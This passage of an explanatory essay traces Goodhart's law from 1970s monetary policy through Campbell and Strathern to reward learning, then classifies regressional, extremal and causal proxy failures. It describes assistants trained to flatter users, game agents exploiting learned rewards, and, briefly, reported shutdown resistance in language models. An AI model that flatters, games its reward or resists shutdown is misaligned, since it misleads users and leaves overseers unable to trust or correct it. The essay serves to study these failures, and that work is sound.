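# Goodhart's law and wireheading: how powerful optimisers reach outcomes nobody endorses

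## Goodhart's law, proxies and reward

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to stop working as a guide once somebody turns it into a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, with the money supply in mind, when he worked at the Bank of England. Social scientists have since applied it to exam results, crime figures and hospital waiting times. Researchers in artificial intelligence apply it to cases where they train a system to score well on some number and it does so without doing what they wanted. Wireheading is the case in which the system takes control of the scoring itself.

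### The money supply and the 1975 statement

A central bank cannot set inflation directly, but it can try to steer something that moves with inflation. Around 1970, the quantity of money looked like a good candidate. Goodhart and A. D. Crockett examined that year whether money was a leading indicator of output and prices. Their first results suggested quite a stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). The British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. Goodhart called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his 1975 conference paper.

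Other countries had similar trouble. Goodhart described it in a later account, which a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). There are several measures of the money stock, and each central bank targeted the one that had so far shown the steadiest relation to nominal incomes (incomes in current prices) and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of that, but Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

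Goodhart turned the observation into a law at the Reserve Bank of Australia's conference in Sydney in July 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke. By his own account, it rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. He later told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that this throwaway line had made him better known than his hundreds of serious articles. A second wording also circulates that drops "tend to", so that the regularity "will collapse" whenever a government relies on it. This stronger version is false, as a case below shows.

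Somewhat better evidence came later. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a comparison by Andersen across several developed economies. In each country, the targeted version of the money stock bore a different relation to the economy than the untargeted versions did. But central banks had picked the version with the best record, and any best record is partly luck, so the chosen version would probably have looked worse afterwards even if nobody had tried to control it. Losing that luck would only bring it down to the level of the others, so if the targets did end up worse than the rest, people must have been reacting to them.

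Goodhart connected his law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that changing a policy alters the behaviour of the people whose past behaviour the policymaker's model describes. Banks and borrowers who face a new control have a reason to rearrange their business around it. Goodhart added that the controllers' behaviour changes too. Authorities that have announced a target want to show that they hit it, and they may ignore manipulation of the figure by those they regulate.

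### Campbell and Strathern

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating public programmes, reached a similar conclusion from evidence about schools and policing. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

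Campbell's clearest case is an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind. The contract tied their pay to each pupil's gain on an achievement test, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a better score on that one test. Campbell accepted that such tests may indicate general achievement well enough when teachers aim at general competence. Once the score becomes the aim, he argued, it loses its value as an indicator and also distorts the teaching. In Texarkana, the school board could no longer tell what the children could do, and the children had spent their lessons memorising answers.

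The police cases show the second harm more starkly, because the pursuit of a statistic changed who got punished and for what. Some American departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve it by not recording complaints or by bargaining with suspects. Campbell cites Skolnick's finding that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, many of which Skolnick believed the burglar had not committed.

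Campbell rightly called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". He collected cases in which indicators went wrong, which show that this happens but not how often. His comparison of Chicago's votes with its census is slightly stronger evidence. People trusted the census more, even though it had few safeguards and the vote had elaborate ones. Campbell's explanation was that votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

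Campbell seems to have noticed the problem before Goodhart, though there is some dispute about this and the law is usually named after Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, wrote that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, wrote that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, and Jeffery Rodamar has traced formulations of Campbell's law back to 1969.

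The British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people now quote, in a 1997 paper on the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure". Strathern traced the habit of setting targets to examinations at Cambridge, where a proposal of 1792 would have given every answer a numerical mark. Once people could measure performance, they could set targets for it. In a passage reproduced in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, she argued that the more everyone expects a good examination result, the less useful the result is for distinguishing between candidates.

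The three statements make different claims, though writers tend to treat them as one. Goodhart's concerns the relation between two quantities, such as a school's test scores and how its pupils later do at work. After enough pressure on the scores, they stop predicting how pupils do at work, but this doesn't mean the pupils are worse off. Campbell's version does imply damage, since the teaching itself gets worse, and the corruption grows as the scores are used more. Strathern's claim is only that the measure has lost its value as a measure, which could be true of a school that had improved. If every pupil honestly earns full marks, the test no longer distinguishes between them, but nobody has suffered.

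Goodhart's statement fails as a universal law. The economist Noah Smith, whom *A New Morality of Attainment* quotes, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Places where people washed their hands more had less infectious disease, and this relation held after governments promoted hand-washing through laws and school lessons. It probably held because washing hands prevents disease, so getting people to wash more also reduced disease. Test scores do not cause understanding in that way. Whether a measure remains useful as a target therefore depends largely on how it is connected to the thing it measures, and on what people can do to change one without the other.

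Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, describe one common way a number can change without a change in what it measures. When nothing is at stake, the value officials report will probably match the true value. Once high figures are rewarded, the reported value drifts upwards, so figures from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Most of this drift does not come from lying. They recall a Soviet cartoon of a nail factory that met its annual target, which the planners had set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The nail was real and no rule forbade it, but it was useless and plainly not what the planners had meant.

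### The vocabulary of optimisation

An *optimiser* is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score highest on some target. A head teacher comparing textbooks is one, and so is a computer program that adjusts a model's settings, so an optimiser need not have a mind or intentions.

The *true goal*, V, is what the designer or agent wants. For a school, it is roughly that the pupils can read, calculate and think for themselves, which nobody has managed to write down in full or measure. The *proxy*, U, is the measurable quantity that the optimiser pursues instead, here the average test score. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* similarly defines a social indicator as a set of statistics that can stand in for something nobody can measure directly. The average test score is a reasonable choice of proxy because U and V usually rise and fall together among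 ordinary schools.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of its target. One simple measure is the number of candidates it searches. Suppose that one teaching scheme in 500 amounts to drilling the actual test items, and that any such scheme beats every honest one on the test. If a head teacher tries schemes at random and keeps the top scorer, the chance of ending up with drilling is about 0.4% after two schemes and about 98% after 2,000.

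The second head teacher may be honest and have no idea why the winning scheme wins, whereas the contractors in Texarkana knew what they were doing. Search can produce the same result as cheating even when nobody cheats, which is largely why the law matters for software. The result in both cases is a *Goodhart effect*, in which optimising the proxy weakens or destroys its link with the true goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the failure as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful, and they distinguish four ways it happens.

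A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the standard theory, an agent facing uncertain outcomes chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A head teacher whose utility function is U, the recorded average, values forged marks as much as real ones, while one whose utility function is V gains nothing from forging them.

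### From ratings to training

*Reward* is the number that a learning system receives as feedback and is trained to increase. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The algorithm uses only the reward, so if the reward is wrong, the adjustment is wrong too.

An AI assistant can take the place of the school in this example. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. The company that runs it wants true and useful answers. It cannot measure truth and usefulness across millions of conversations, so it asks people to rate the answers. Ratings are a reasonable proxy because people often recognise a good answer, but a rater in a hurry may also prefer an answer because it is confident, long or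 flattering.

Training needs far more scores than people can supply. Engineers therefore build a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements and then supplies the reward in place of a person. The whole procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and in its usual form it has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, many thousands of times over.
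2. Engineers fit the reward model so that the gap between its scores for two answers predicts the choice. In the usual formula the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B))), so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

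The assistant's training signal is now two steps removed from the true goal. What raters approve of can differ from what is true and useful, and the reward model can misjudge what raters would approve of. The reward model's errors are likely to be largest for answers unlike any in the original comparisons, and training hard to maximise its score can push the assistant towards such answers.

Engineers commonly try to contain this with a penalty based on *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained assistant gives answer y, and π₀(y) for the same probability before this training. Then

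KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when nothing has changed. If the original model flattered the user in 10% of its answers and the trained one does so in 50%, and nothing else has changed, the divergence is about 0.51; at 90% it is about 1.76. Training then aims for a high value of

average U − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where a larger β holds the assistant closer to where it started. The penalty limits the distance and takes no account of the direction. A move towards honesty and an equally large move towards flattery cost the same.

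Every part of the procedure can work as intended, with scores rising and the divergence within its limit, while the assistant gets steadily better at telling people what they like to hear. The company did not want that. Many users would not want it either if they saw it clearly, though they may have given the high ratings themselves. Whether they count as endorsing it depends on whether they are asked before, after or on reflection. How can a process that succeeds by its own measure produce a result that its designers, its users and perhaps the system itself would reject?

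## What it means to endorse an outcome

Endorsing an outcome means approving of it from some stated standpoint. The users who gave a flattering assistant high ratings probably did not approve of being flattered. Many of them thought the answers were honest and approved of that, but a rating does not distinguish approval of honesty from approval of flattery.

A person can choose something without endorsing the result. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the case of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A fulfils his request without helping him, and although he expected to be pleased with it, he will reject the result when he opens it. People can also expect an outcome without endorsing it, as when a company releases an assistant knowing that it will flatter some users and regrets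 every case. Satisfaction also differs from endorsement, because it is a feeling that can rest on false beliefs.

### Wanting to want

Wanting is the hardest of these to tell apart from endorsing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of the difference in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt called the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act the person's "will". A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Lecture notes from Pomona College use Frankfurt's example of a doctor to show how a second-order desire differs from a second-order volition. The doctor wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but he does not want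 the craving to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and takes it despite wanting not to want it. His behaviour suggests a strong preference for the drug, yet he can say that the force moving him is not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but does not care whether he acts on it or on any conflicting desire. A dealer's sales records would show no difference between the two men. Clicks and viewing hours have the same limitation, so using them as a proxy for what people like means treating someone who hates how long she scrolls as someone who likes scrolling.

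A third addict, who is delighted with his addiction, poses a problem for the account. He would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but Frankfurt holds that he "has made his will his own" (quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout). The drug may have caused his delight, and it is unclear whether that matters. The Pomona notes raise a similar question about upbringing, as well as the question of why anyone should stop at the second order. A third-order desire could overrule the second, and no level has obvious authority over the rest. Frankfurt's distinction shows that a person can reject what she wants, but it doesn't settle which of her judgements to consult when they change over time.

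### Before, after and on reflection

Suppose a novelist asks an AI assistant for comments on her drafts. At first she wants brutal honesty. The assistant's training has rewarded praise, so it praises every chapter. A year later she is content, rates the assistant highly and says she would not change it. Now suppose a friend shows her everything relevant. The assistant praises all manuscripts about equally, two publishers have turned her book down for a fault the assistant never mentioned, and she abandoned an earlier book after one savage review. With time to think and no pressure from anyone, she would ask for accurate comments, gently worded.

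She has now chosen three different things: brutal comments beforehand, praise afterwards, and, on reflection, accurate comments made gently. Calling the praise "unendorsed" is therefore incomplete unless we say from which standpoint, since her earlier and reflective selves reject it but her later self does not.

Each standpoint has a defect. Beforehand, the praise hasn't influenced her, but she doesn't know how brutal comments would affect her. Afterwards, she can judge from experience, but a year of praise may have influenced her judgement. Reflection corrects for ignorance and pressure, but it is usually hypothetical, so somebody has to predict what she would say and may predict whatever suits them.

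Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", an ambitious version of the reflective standpoint. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, so far as their wishes then agreed. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing, even though Fred decided on it.

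For Yudkowsky, how far to trust such a verdict depends on its distance, spread and muddle. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to the person as she is now. Spread is how unpredictable the verdict is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself. The novelist's verdict has a short distance because she would agree with it once she saw the evidence. Between friends, Yudkowsky would go no further than this short distance, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter.

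He also gives objections more weight than approvals. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason not to let anyone destroy existing cheesecake.

It is also doubtful that a long extrapolation of someone's values shows what that person endorses. The essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a modern computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain mathematical grid could end up blank. Enough education might turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, but it is hard to see why the computer scientist's judgement would then be evidence of what the hunter-gatherer endorses. The reflective standpoint seems most reliable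 when it needs only a few missing facts and a little thought.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that gives people any experiences they choose. A woman floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believes that she is writing a great novel. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her experiences for the next two. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in. He argued that we want to do things as well as experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not.

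If asked, the woman in the tank would say her life was going wonderfully. But she would be approving of a life that contains a great novel, and there is no novel. Nozick made the same point without the tank in 1989, describing a man whose critics and friends only pretend to admire his art, whose partner is unfaithful and whose children detest him, and who never finds out. The man's happiness is real, but he isn't endorsing the life he has, because he has never considered it. The woman's ten minutes outside the tank are more informative. If she knows the facts and goes back in, she has approved of the tank itself, though two years of bliss may have influenced her.

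Nozick was right that most people refuse to enter the experience machine. Weijers (2013) put the original scenario to students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% would stay even if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as an explanation.

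The prison result is weak evidence for this, since most people would avoid prison whatever they thought of reality, and only 24 students answered that version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 13% chose to leave but doesn't mention the prison, which makes the bias look larger than it probably is. The Monaco result is harder to explain in other ways.

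Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in the machine and had enjoyed that half far more. About 55% said that Boris should choose the machine. Rowland replied that people could value reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighed it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. According to an objection in the encyclopedia, they couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most people apparently give reality some weight, and many would give it up for enough pleasure.

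People's answers about the experience machine depend partly on where they imagine themselves starting. Someone who refuses to enter does so partly because she is attached to the life she has, and someone already inside may stay for the same reason. So if people are asked about a change only after it has happened, some of their approval comes from attachment to their new situation.

### Approval that the process produces

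Some processes directly cause people to approve of the outcome. Imagine a drug whose only reliable effect is that people who take it are glad they did. Nearly all of them would say in a survey that they were in favour of it, even if it had ruined their lives, but only because the drug had changed what they approve of.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such approval is worth. Call an outcome good if the person would approve of it on informed reflection. Then

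odds of good after hearing approval = odds before × P(approval | good) / P(approval | bad).

Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be good or bad. If people approve of 95% of good outcomes and 20% of bad ones, approval raises the chance that the outcome is good to about 83%. If the process gets people to approve of 90% of bad outcomes, approval raises that chance only to about 51%. Complaints remain somewhat more informative. People now complain about 10% of bad outcomes and 5% of good ones, so a complaint lowers the chance to about 33%. This is a reason, separate from Yudkowsky's, for giving more weight to "no" than to "yes".

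Some approvals that follow a change of values can still count as endorsement. A boy whose parents make him learn the cello may resent it at ten and be grateful at thirty, even though the lessons are why he cares about music at all. I think two tests matter in both his case and the novelist's. The first is whether the person still approves after learning where the approval came from, and the second is whether the process would have made them approve of a bad result too. The cellist can know how his tastes formed and remain grateful, and bad lessons would probably have put him off. The novelist's contentment fails both tests, and so does the craving of someone with a brain electrode whose stimulation makes them want more of it.

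Sometimes people's preferences change to fit what is available without anyone having designed the process. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences that shrink in this way *adaptive preferences*, and he distinguished them from a person's deliberate effort to want less. They are a problem for the view that a society does well when it satisfies people's wants. If deprivation has already led people to want less, satisfying their wants is easy and is little evidence that the society is doing well.

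A woman whom the law bars from university may say, sincerely, that she never wished to go. One test of this is to lift the bar and see whether she applies. The test isn't decisive, because a new opportunity can change her preferences as well as reveal them. It is also risky to let outsiders discount what poor or excluded people say about their own lives, and Yudkowsky's rule about friends applies strongly here.

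Numerical measures, like deprivation, can change what people want. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who took a long European holiday with one of his relatives. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their fitness trackers showed them short of the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to value steps so highly. He calls this *value capture*, which happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of them, and that version takes over the person's reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, crisp measures have a competitive advantage in private thought and when people justify themselves to others. For example, "I did 12,000 steps" is harder to dispute than "I had a good day". In an earlier talk, Nguyen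 (2021) described the harm as a loss of autonomy, because people stop working out for themselves what they value.

Value capture differs from the Goodhart effects in schools and central banks. A school board that pursues test scores can still notice that the children cannot read, and care about it, because the proxy U has diverged from the true goal V without replacing it. In value capture, V moves towards U until the two match, so the person no longer has the values that would have made them object. The holiday story is only an anecdote, and it comes from the relative whose dinners John and Shelley cancelled. They might say that they had come to care about their health, but their satisfaction with the step count is poor evidence for that, since the step count may have produced the satisfaction.

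### Endorsement in an AI system

We can ask whether an AI system endorses an outcome without assuming that the system has feelings. In a minimal sense, a system rejects an outcome if the outcome ranks low by the goals the system acts on or the principles it states. A chess program rejects giving away its queen in this sense, because it ranks the resulting position near the bottom.

An assistant's goals can conflict with the principles it states. Asked in general whether an assistant should praise a bad novel, the novelist's assistant may well answer that honesty matters more, and then praise the novel anyway. The praise ranks low by the principle it states and high by the goal it acts on, so we have to specify which we mean when we say the assistant endorses an outcome, much as we have to specify a standpoint for a person.

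The assistant resembles the unwilling addict, but perhaps only superficially. Raters like being praised and also like hearing that honesty matters, so training could have produced both the flattery and the stated principle without any conflict between them. The stated principle is better evidence if the system identifies flattery in transcripts without knowing which model wrote them, keeps to its verdict when the questioner plainly hopes for the opposite one, and acts on the principle even when that lowers its score. Even then, the behaviour may be role-play. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth mentions evidence that current language models resist being shut down, but adds that it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

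The three standpoints apply only partly to AI systems. An agent that judges plans by its present goals has a standpoint before the outcome, and developers can question a system after retraining it. Uncoerced reflection is harder to make sense of when developers can train the system into a different view. A system's approval also doesn't reassure anyone else, since, as Neth points out, an AI could satisfy every axiom of rational preference in decision theory and still kill everyone.

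On the thin reading, a system could reject an outcome without experiencing anything. If systems can suffer, one might also suffer from an outcome that its own goals rank highly. So we can use the thin reading to establish that a process led to an outcome that violates the system's principles, but not that the process harmed the system.

### Whether there are true values to betray

A sceptic may reply that people have no true goal V for any proxy to miss. Their preferences shift with the wording of the question and what they are used to. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study by Löhr in which even philosophers gave inconsistent answers across versions of the experience machine story, and were only slightly more consistent than other people. If people make up their preferences as they go along, the novelist simply liked different things at different times,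 and "what she really wanted" is whichever answer an observer favours.

The case against proxies doesn't require a complete and permanent ranking of outcomes, which the sceptic is probably right to say nobody has. Neth examines several conditions under which maximising a proxy is bad in the long run, and they make different assumptions about V. One requires only that some attainable states be best. Another requires an order of better and worse, which may leave some pairs of states unranked. The V in the formulas can therefore stand for something much less complete than a full ranking.

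An outcome can also be bad by everyone's ranking, even if the rankings conflict. In this report, people reject an outcome from every available standpoint if there is a single alternative that every standpoint ranks above it. If the alternatives differed, each party might prefer a different replacement, and there might be no change that all of them would accept. The gigantic nail in the Soviet cartoon meets this condition. Builders, planners and factory workers could disagree about how many nails of each size to make, but all of them would prefer an ordinary mixture to one nail that nobody can use. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Fred, whom he also imagines as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system. Fred would still not want anyone to cover the solar system with paperclips.

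The reply is weaker against gradual changes. The novelist's later self likes the praise, so she doesn't reject it from every standpoint. We can still discount her later approval because she would withdraw it if she learned how it came about. This depends on how she would respond to certain facts, not on a hidden true self. John and Shelley's case is harder. If they knew exactly how the trackers had changed them and would still choose the steps, only their earlier selves and their friends would object, and it is not clear that the couple would be making a mistake.

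## Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

A school can top the league table because its pupils were lucky on the day or because somebody altered the marks. In both cases the score U overstates V, what the pupils can do, but the school board should respond very differently to luck than to tampering. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted such failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. MIRI announced a fuller version, written with David Manheim, in *New paper* (2018).

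In that version, Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever acts on the proxy the "regulator". Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, in which the regulator picks high scorers from what already exists. Causal failures require an intervention that changes something, and adversarial failures require a second agent with its own goals.

### Regressional: luck in the score

In the simplest model, U = V + X, where X is noise unrelated to V. For a school, X might come from a lenient examiner or an exam that happened to cover what the class had just revised. A board that picks the school with the highest U selects partly for high V and partly for high X, so the school's V will usually be lower than its score suggests.

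Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much lower. If V and X are independent and both follow a normal curve, then

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where E stands for an average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. Suppose V and X both have mean 0 and variance 1. A school that scores 4 then has an expected V of 2, and a school that scores 2 has an expected V of 1. The board should still choose the school that scored 4, which has only about a 0.2% chance of being below average. It should just expect half of what the score promises.

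The remedy is to make this correction before relying on the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" If every school's score is equally noisy, the correction changes the estimates but not the ranking. It can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a small school scores 4 with a noise variance of 3, and a large school scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25. The small school's expected V is 1 and the large school's is 2, so the board should prefer the large school. To make the correction, the board needs to know roughly how noisy each score is. If it doesn't, it can give the winner a second test whose errors are independent of the first one's.

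Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the mildest. In the normal model, expected V always rises with U, however hard the board selects, although this can fail when the noise is heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues used the rule to interpret their experiments, in which a large reward model replaced human raters and supplied the true score. The true score rose at first and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Ordinary noise can't produce that fall, so something else must have caused it.

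### Extremal: scores outside the usual range

Gao and colleagues think it was mostly extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes U into a range where its relation to V no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

One way is *model insufficiency*. The same relation between U and V holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version that is accurate only over the range observed so far. Suppose teachers who chase extra points take time from sleep and from subjects the test leaves out, so that V = U − U²/40, with both measured in points above the average school. Up to a score of 4, the squared term subtracts at most 0.4, so a board that has only seen such scores will reasonably treat V and U as equal. But V peaks at 10 when U is 20, and falls back to zero when U reaches 40.

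The other is a *change of regime*, where the relation between proxy and goal changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so the damage is worse than you would expect from the readings. The same thing happened to the head teacher who tried teaching schemes at random, since higher scores meant better teaching only up to a point, beyond which they came mostly from drilling.

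Garrabrant illustrates this with points scattered inside a circle centred on zero, where the proxy U and the goal V are correlated. If we sample some points and keep the one with the highest U, taking more samples improves both U and V at first. With enough samples, the chosen point lies at the far edge of the circle, where U is at its maximum and V is zero, because the circle's boundary now determines the choice and the correlation no longer matters.

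How soon this happens depends on the distribution and the search method. With a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5 (in standard deviations), the winner's expected V peaks at about 2.7 after roughly 20,000 samples. After about a hundred million, it has fallen to around 2, no better than after a hundred. Blind sampling approaches the edge very slowly here, but a process that moves step by step towards higher U, such as reinforcement learning, could get there much sooner.

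*Embedded Agency* compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation. A board can measure the noise among ordinary schools, but it has no data on schools that score higher than any has so far. A correct probability distribution over what might happen at those scores would solve the problem in principle, but the board would need a way to obtain one.

The practical remedy is to stop short of the maximum. If the head teacher picked at random from the best 5% of the 2,000 schemes instead of taking the top scorer, the chance of choosing drilling would fall from about 98% to about 4%, though an honest scheme chosen this way would be slightly worse on average. Researchers call this *quantilization*. The KL penalty has a similar purpose.

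### Means treated as ends

A reward learned from people's choices can also fail because people approve of steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true will keep cooking vegetables even if it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

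Marklund and colleagues built an example in which this error is disastrous, even though rewarding useful steps should at least encourage the agent to take them. An agent moves between a waiting area that gives a reward of 0, a ladder that gives −1 per step, and a prize. It can stay on the ladder indefinitely, but collecting the prize sends it back to the waiting area.

Suppose the prize is worth 20 and the agent needs 100 steps, on average, to get from the waiting area to the ladder. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives the ladder +1 instead of −1, because people approved of the agent being on its way to the prize. Under the learned reward, a full round earns about 0.21 per step and staying on the ladder earns 1 per step, so an agent that maximises it will stay on the ladder forever. Its true reward will then be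 −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion between a state's own reward and its prospects has this effect in the example once the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. It also proves that a common method of learning rewards can produce this confusion. The method assumes that people compare short stretches of behaviour by the rewards within them. If people also consider what will follow, and they compare single steps, the method learns the prospects instead of the rewards.

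An environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot revisit the most rewarding states often but can easily revisit some poorly rewarded state with good prospects. The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. Finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that repeatedly gets its patients to resist a compulsion for one minute but never builds up to a cure.

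The therapist is hypothetical, and the result about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their formal definition of confusion to be too strict for real learned rewards. But the mechanism is believable, and fixing it case by case would be hard. If a company stopped the therapist from repeating one-minute exercises, the therapist might settle on another intermediate step.

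The paper doesn't use Garrabrant's categories. The failure looks mostly extremal, because people climb the ladder to get somewhere else and hardly anyone stays on it, so the fault in the learned reward had little chance to appear. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, classify a similar case as change of regime. An agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to hit the same reward blocks repeatedly instead of following the track. Marklund and colleagues cite the same game as an example of rewarding means.

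### Causal: changing the score without changing the goal

Causal Goodhart arises only from interventions, so it disappears if the regulator goes back to choosing among scores it hasn't influenced. A university that admits applicants with high marks is selecting, and it gets able students if marks track ability. But a parent who pays someone to raise a child's marks is intervening, which doesn't make the child more able.

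Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where a regulator can intervene. The first is a *shared cause* of U and V. Suppose that each pupil's score and learning both equal the pupil's sleep quality plus independent noise, and that sleep quality and both noise terms have variance 1. The correlation between score and learning is then 0.5. If the school gets every pupil to sleep as well as possible, average scores and average learning both go up, but sleep quality no longer varies, so the correlation falls to zero and scores can no longer be used to tell who has learned more.

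A regulator can also intervene on an *intermediary*, a variable through which V affects U. For example, pupils who understand a subject tend to write fluent answers, and examiners reward fluency. If a school teaches its pupils stock phrases, their answers become more fluent and their scores rise whether or not they understand the subject.

The third kind of intervention is *metric manipulation*, in which the regulator sets U directly, as when a teacher changes the marks after a test. The recorded marks then no longer come from the test, so it doesn't matter how well the test measured learning.

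This can happen even to someone who understands the system well, according to Manheim and Garrabrant. An engineer with a perfect model of the wind in a valley can make the model inaccurate by building windmills there, because enough windmills slow the wind. Calling the model perfect seems slightly overstated, since it left out the effect of windmills, which the engineer needed to know. But the model was accurate until the engineer acted on it, and past data alone would not have shown the problem.

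The same proxy can fail in different ways depending on what connects it to the goal. Gao and colleagues use the length of an assistant's answers as an example. If length itself improves answers up to a point, a reward model that has seen only moderate lengths may favour answers far longer than that, which is an extremal failure. If longer answers tend to be better only because they are more informative, adding words without information doesn't improve them even at moderate lengths, which is a causal failure.

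To guard against causal failures, the regulator has to find out what produces V. A board could introduce a new teaching method in half its schools, chosen at random, and use a test that doesn't count towards the schools' targets to compare learning in the two groups. This would expose the stock phrases but do little about altered marks. For those, the board needs examiners whom the school cannot influence.

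### Adversarial: somebody else knows the target

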